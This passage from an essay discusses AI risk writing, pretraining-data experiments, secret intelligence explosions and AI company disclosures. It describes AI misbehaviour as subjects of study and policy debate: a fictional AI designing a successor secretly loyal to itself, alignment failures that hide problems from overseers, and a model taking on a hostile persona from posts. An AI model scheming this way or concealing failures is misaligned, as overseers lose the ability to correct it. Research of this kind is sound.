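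Kokotajlo answered, using the comparison with raccoons in a rocket, that nobody should trust such a system even after its developers had removed the stories. He added that a company careless enough to fail for that reason would probably fail for another reason anyway.

MIRI gives a similar reply in *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that someone on the internet will always say things a developer would rather they didn't, so a plan that depends on nobody criticising it is a bad plan. An AI clever enough to be dangerous could also work out on its own that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Silence would therefore remove almost none of the danger and would leave the public less able to respond.

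The same page describes a small example of the problem. One version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The next version read the resulting posts and also identified itself as MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares blamed xAI, not the people who had complained.

These replies address whether people should keep quiet, but not whether the text has any effect, which researchers can test. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained a set of language models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

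The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and the other's showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high.

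The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. An AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the scenarios from books, blog posts and other texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that story, an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor and works out how to make the successor loyal to Agent-4. In the scenario based on this passage, the model has to choose between a successor that shares its developers' goals and one that secretly shares the model's own goals.

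For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had written artificial documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, in order to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Text used in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
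| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering writing about AI out of these models' pretraining data cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter flagged more than 9 percent of the documents, including general discussion of AI and old science fiction, so the result cannot show how much of the harm came from safety researchers' warnings.

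The extra stories of misaligned AI are more like a published scenario, and they had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent on the questions they matched and made no difference on the others. Both rates are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The stories also added about 5.5 billion tokens of text, as much as 110,000 different scenarios of 50,000 tokens each. *AI 2027* is very unlikely to add that much, even with many summaries and imitations. Larger models might learn more from fewer examples, but this experiment did not test that.

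Some of the effect remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read extra stories of aligned AI. However, the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggested that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early on may make a model easier to train out of it. But they also found that adding such stories in some other ways did cause lasting harm.

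Choosing between two written answers is very different from running a company's computers for a month, and a model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do may not match what the model itself does with real tools. Still, training text can clearly influence what a model treats as normal behaviour for an AI.

Kokotajlo and MIRI were right, however, to expect developers to deal with this problem. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and developers can do it without asking anybody to stop writing. Adding the good examples in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, and the models' average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points. If a developer can offset millions of stories about hostile AI this easily, the worry about training data is a weak reason to withhold a forecast.

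### What a real test would need

The remaining uncertainty about training data is easier to study than what would have happened in 2010 without Yudkowsky, which nobody can test. A single run in this experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing on one advanced chip, or the same work spread over many chips. Researchers could train another model with only the safety forecasts removed, leaving in the films and the news, and see what changed.

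For people, the best substitute would be records from the time of a decision. One example is an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came to light in *Musk v. Altman* and was quoted by Simon Willison. Altman wrote that one reason for a decision was that it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email isn't about warnings, but it is the right sort of evidence because it is a dated record of a motive, written before anyone knew how things would turn out. A message from 2015 in which OpenAI's founders discussed Yudkowsky's essays would be much stronger evidence than a tweet from 2023.

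A memo that cites *AI 2027* would not by itself show that the scenario changed a decision, since Kokotajlo's point was that companies would cite it for things they already wanted to do. A researcher would also need to know what the company or ministry had planned before the text appeared. If a board had already approved a new data centre in March 2025, a reference to the scenario in its May announcement would not show any influence. There would be evidence of harm from the attention the scenario drew if the board had rejected the data centre in March and approved it in May, and the minutes gave the scenario as the reason. The same standard should apply to the benefits. An official's praise proves little, but it would be some evidence of a benefit if the official had opposed a safety rule before reading the scenario and supported it afterwards.

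Dates alone could mislead about the effects of *AI 2027*, because Forethought's papers and METR's well-known chart came out only a few weeks earlier, in March 2025, and AI companies were making their own announcements throughout. A better test would compare people who read the scenario with similar people who had not. Suppose investors planned to put $100 million into AI companies and put in $130 million after reading it. If similar investors who had not read it also planned $100 million but put in $125 million, the scenario would account for at most about $5 million of the extra $30 million. It might account for less, since people who choose to read a long forecast about AI are probably more enthusiastic about AI to begin with.

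Researchers could avoid that last problem by sending a scenario to a random selection of officials or investors but not to others, then asking both groups some months later what they had funded or supported. This would work best with a new scenario that few of them had already seen. The experiment could show whether a typical reader becomes more cautious or more eager to race. It would probably miss the rare reader who goes on to found a company, and Altman's account of OpenAI suggests that one such reader can matter more than all the others.

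## From researchers' silence to worry about company secrecy

MIRI's 2018 policy was about which of its own results to withhold. By 2025, many people in AI safety were more worried about what AI companies might withhold from everyone else. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company over a few months, and voters, legislators and most scientists might learn of it only when it was over.

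Most of the researchers Transformer spoke to in 2025 for *When AI starts writing itself* believed that a company's best internal model was only one release ahead of its public one. Investors value a company partly for its technical lead, so hiding a better model is expensive. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said of such models, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson expected companies to become more secretive once AI did most of their research, because they might then keep their best models private to stay ahead of rivals. By November 2026, OpenAI had included an unreleased internal model in a published chart.

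### How an intelligence explosion could stay secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a company might keep an intelligence explosion secret. Its author thought this was somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

A company that used its best models mainly for research would have less reason to sell them to millions of customers. It might fear that rivals would work harder if they saw it pulling ahead, or that a hostile country would steal a model and catch up. It might also fear its own government, which could slow the project down, stop it or nationalise it. If the government instead supported the project for military reasons, it would be secret by default.

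Large secrets tend to leak because many people know them. To explain why AI workers might change this, the author imagined a secret weapons project in North Korea whose staff cannot leave the site, take frequent lie-detector tests and have all their conversations monitored. These measures are expensive, and people work badly under them. They would cost much less with AI workers, because the company can record everything that goes into and out of the AIs and erase their memories. A very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move the employees it no longer needed to other projects, so that a sudden wave of departures did not reveal the secret.

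Larger teams are less likely to keep a secret, as Conjecture's arithmetic from 2022 shows. If each person is 99 percent reliable, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is about 5 percent for 300 people and about 82 percent for 20.

Money would be harder to raise secretly. The author guessed that an intelligence explosion might cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, and used $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private companies have paid for projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But OpenAI had a famous product to show its investors. A secretive company could earn money by selling weaker models to the public, or by letting a few trading firms use stronger ones under tight restrictions.

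Outsiders would have no part in the most important decisions and little time to prepare for superintelligence. If a researcher at the company tried to warn them on social media that the intelligence explosion had started, many would dismiss the warning as more hype. Outsiders could also learn little from looking at the data centres, because those that serve customers look much like those that run automated researchers.

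The author took several objections seriously. Training a powerful model might require constant contact with customers, foreign spies would probably find out, and satellites can photograph a large data centre. One commenter doubted that a leading company could get so far ahead, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. If only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would at least know which ones to watch.

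The same commenter expected steady acceleration rather than a sudden jump. The author answered that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its research speeds up tenfold, each release contains five years of progress at the old pace, though the company's staff have seen every step.

Another commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large volume of internal correspondence. The author became somewhat more hopeful about whistleblowers as a result, and suggested that employees decide in advance what they would have to see before speaking out, and whom they would tell. A published scenario could help officials judge such evidence faster, because they would already know what an intelligence explosion might look like from inside a company. But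 a series of failed forecasts could make the same officials more likely to dismiss the evidence.

### Kokotajlo changes his mind about openness

Kokotajlo had worried about secrecy since at least 2024. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* with the AI Futures Project, an essay that had been in his drafts for a year. He guessed that the public typically heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to lengthen that gap while they used the AGI to build better systems.

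He thought this would leave a few dozen people to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Some alignment failures cause a system to hide the problem from the people who could fix it. Once AI is more capable than people and has access to everything, one such failure could be catastrophic. Even if the AI were trustworthy, the few people giving it orders could use it to seize power.

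Kokotajlo did not expect the president to be much of a safeguard. A project hidden from the White House would risk being shut down if someone exposed it, so its leaders would have good reason to involve the president early. The president might then regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

He had previously believed almost the opposite. He thought openness about AGI development would set off an intense race, which someone who cut corners on safety would win, and that the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to reach AGI first. He now wrote that "the rivals will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that even good people would be tempted to abuse such power. He expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public did not, just as Stalin had found out about the Manhattan Project when Congress had not.

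This is the clearest written reversal in this history. It concerns companies announcing their own milestones, not outsiders publishing forecasts, but it rests on the same premise as the defence of *AI 2027*, that the race has already started. It also has the same weakness regarding investors.

In his essay, Kokotajlo proposed that chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies publish their best internal test scores once their models pass certain thresholds. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models a company was using internally. Each company would also publish its "safety case", a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and would let employees criticise it openly without prior approval. Kokotajlo estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's reasoning.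 He accepted that bad actors would also learn some things sooner.

A commenter replied that American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a leading company published its scores and its staff talked freely, competitors could learn which research directions were working and use the news to raise money. They could also train their own models on the outputs of the leading company's models.

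Someone answered that these are good reasons for one company not to disclose alone, but that a rule for every company should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. A company with a comfortable lead might spend the extra time on safety or use it to go faster. If it would go faster, the public loses little when its lead shrinks. The first commenter was partly persuaded, but added that the companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety most seriously. If so, compulsory openness would pass knowledge from careful companies to reckless ones. Neither estimated how much knowledge this would transfer, though the case for openness depends heavily on the amount.

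### Everything except the model weights

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went much further in *Plan A*, a scenario in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a network learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would make training code, network designs and experimental results available to almost anyone. In 2018 MIRI had been most anxious to avoid disclosing usable technical methods of this kind.

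The weights would stay inside guarded data centres, along with much of the training data. To keep them there, the team proposes limiting all outgoing information to about a megabyte per second and copying everything that leaves to a public database. A written description of a new algorithm could get out in a second, but a trillion-byte file of weights would take more than eleven days even using the whole connection, and people could see it leaving.

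The team also doubted that anyone could keep algorithms secret for long, because researchers can carry the main ideas out in their heads. It made a very rough estimate of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Auditors publish edited reports and researchers can come and go | 47% |
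| Researchers and auditors stay inside and send nothing out | 14% |

On these figures, full openness leaks 20 percentage points more than edited reports. The team thought this was worth accepting because it feared bad regulation more than secret projects. If only companies and a few officials could see the research, the officials would have to get their advice from the people they were regulating. Sharing every algorithm would also remove much of the commercial reward for finding a better one first.

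A commenter on the launch post thought it was dangerous for researchers to keep publishing freely, because one of them might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and limits on giant data centres would then be useless. The commenter pointed out that Google gave away the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, and wanted advanced AI research to be treated more like military radar or nuclear weapons, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing it.

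One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the damage. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, secrecy would let each government run it without the other being able to tell. The critic thought extinction would probably follow in that case too, and wanted secrecy mainly to delay the discovery.

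Someone else objected that new techniques could make existing downloadable models dangerous, and that a company would still profit from being first even if it had to share its ideas. In answer to the second point, a commenter reported that Romeo Dean, of the AI Futures Project, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. This reliance on regulation weakens *Plan A* as an argument for openness today, because the plan publishes algorithms under a treaty that restricts their use, and no such treaty exists.

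### What the companies now disclose themselves

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released information that AI companies usually keep private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first piece of text that actually comes next, p₂ to the second and so on for N pieces, its loss is

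L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Lower is better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would score zero. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the same quantity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) gives the typical probability the model assigned to the right answer:

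| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Upper end of the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 | 50% |

OpenAI tested the models on its own code, so the probabilities would be different for novels or news. But they show that a small change in prediction can accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

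Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

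gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the steep line could be explained without recursive self-improvement. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The line would then be steep mostly because the company was catching up. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but called it the hypothesis to beat and thought METR should have included it.

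OpenAI's figures give this some support. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at METR's slow trend. The trend from 2022 to early 2026 therefore probably averages a quick early improvement with a long stall, which makes the recent pace look more unusual than it is. AI researchers may still have contributed, but the loss figures alone cannot show how much.

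Pachocki hoped companies would use loss to slow themselves down. Each could adopt "common limits" and promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss.

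Loss can also diverge from other measures. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but two broader indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR hypothesized on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

### Forecasting after the disclosures

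These disclosures probably make it a little less hazardous for developers to read outside scenarios. Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors can see, for example, that better pretraining still improves models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the post as rare evidence on that question from a closed laboratory. A competitor deciding where to spend its next billion dollars would learn more from OpenAI's measurements than from a story about a fictional company. OpenAI also made its own forecast that many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

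The hazard has changed less for investors and officials, because few of them will be moved by a loss of 0.76 until somebody turns it into a vivid story.

Forecasts are still needed alongside the disclosures, because somebody has to work out what follows from the numbers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, did this with another METR report that November. He divided the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first link now looked much stronger to him. His view of the second changed only slightly, because although AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of chips, a shortage could still come later. The third looked somewhat stronger because recent progress had come more easily than he expected. He concluded that full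 automation of AI research was considerably closer than he had thought, but became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

An official who saw only the headline measurements could easily confuse those two conclusions. Companies also choose what to publish and can stop at any time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the loss figures and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its own curve soon afterwards. Companies may therefore sometimes compete to be open, but a government cannot count on that continuing when the next figures are embarrassing or commercially valuable.

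### Announcing a discovery without the method

OpenAI published how far its loss had fallen, but not how to lower it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, is a clearer example of publishing a result without the method. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, and in public they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

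They added that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies decided to switch to those standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. A bank can do the same without knowing how the attack works, so the warning helps defenders even though it contains no instructions.

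It also tells attackers that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense. The Record (2026) later reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both reports helped the public judge the danger but also gave attackers a better idea of where to look.

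The two companies made their discoveries separately, so another developer with a comparable model could probably make them too. Withholding the method gives people time to change their systems, but perhaps not much.

A warning about an intelligence explosion is harder to act on because governments have no safer standard ready to adopt. But it can also leave out the method, as Davidson's 2023 report did. The British agency's role is worth copying too. It publicly confirmed a secret discovery without revealing the details, and an auditor could similarly confirm how much of its research a company had automated.

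### Written rules that remain

MIRI's nondisclosure rule is still the best-known written one at a safety group. It was apparently still in use when MIRI published its new strategy in January 2024, and MIRI does not appear to have announced its end. But research is no longer MIRI's priority, so the rule probably covers much less work than it did in 2018. It is unclear whether Conjecture still applies its 2022 policy. METR's caution is narrower and applies to its test tasks and methods, so METR can still publish results and forecasts.

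METR also has to keep secrets for the companies it examines. When it prepared its 2026 report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, the companies could redact what they had told it. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information. One employee who tested a company's systems spent three weeks hiding what he knew in meetings with his own manager. When METR could talk to more people, they raised many considerations the small group had missed, as had happened to Kwa's team at MIRI.
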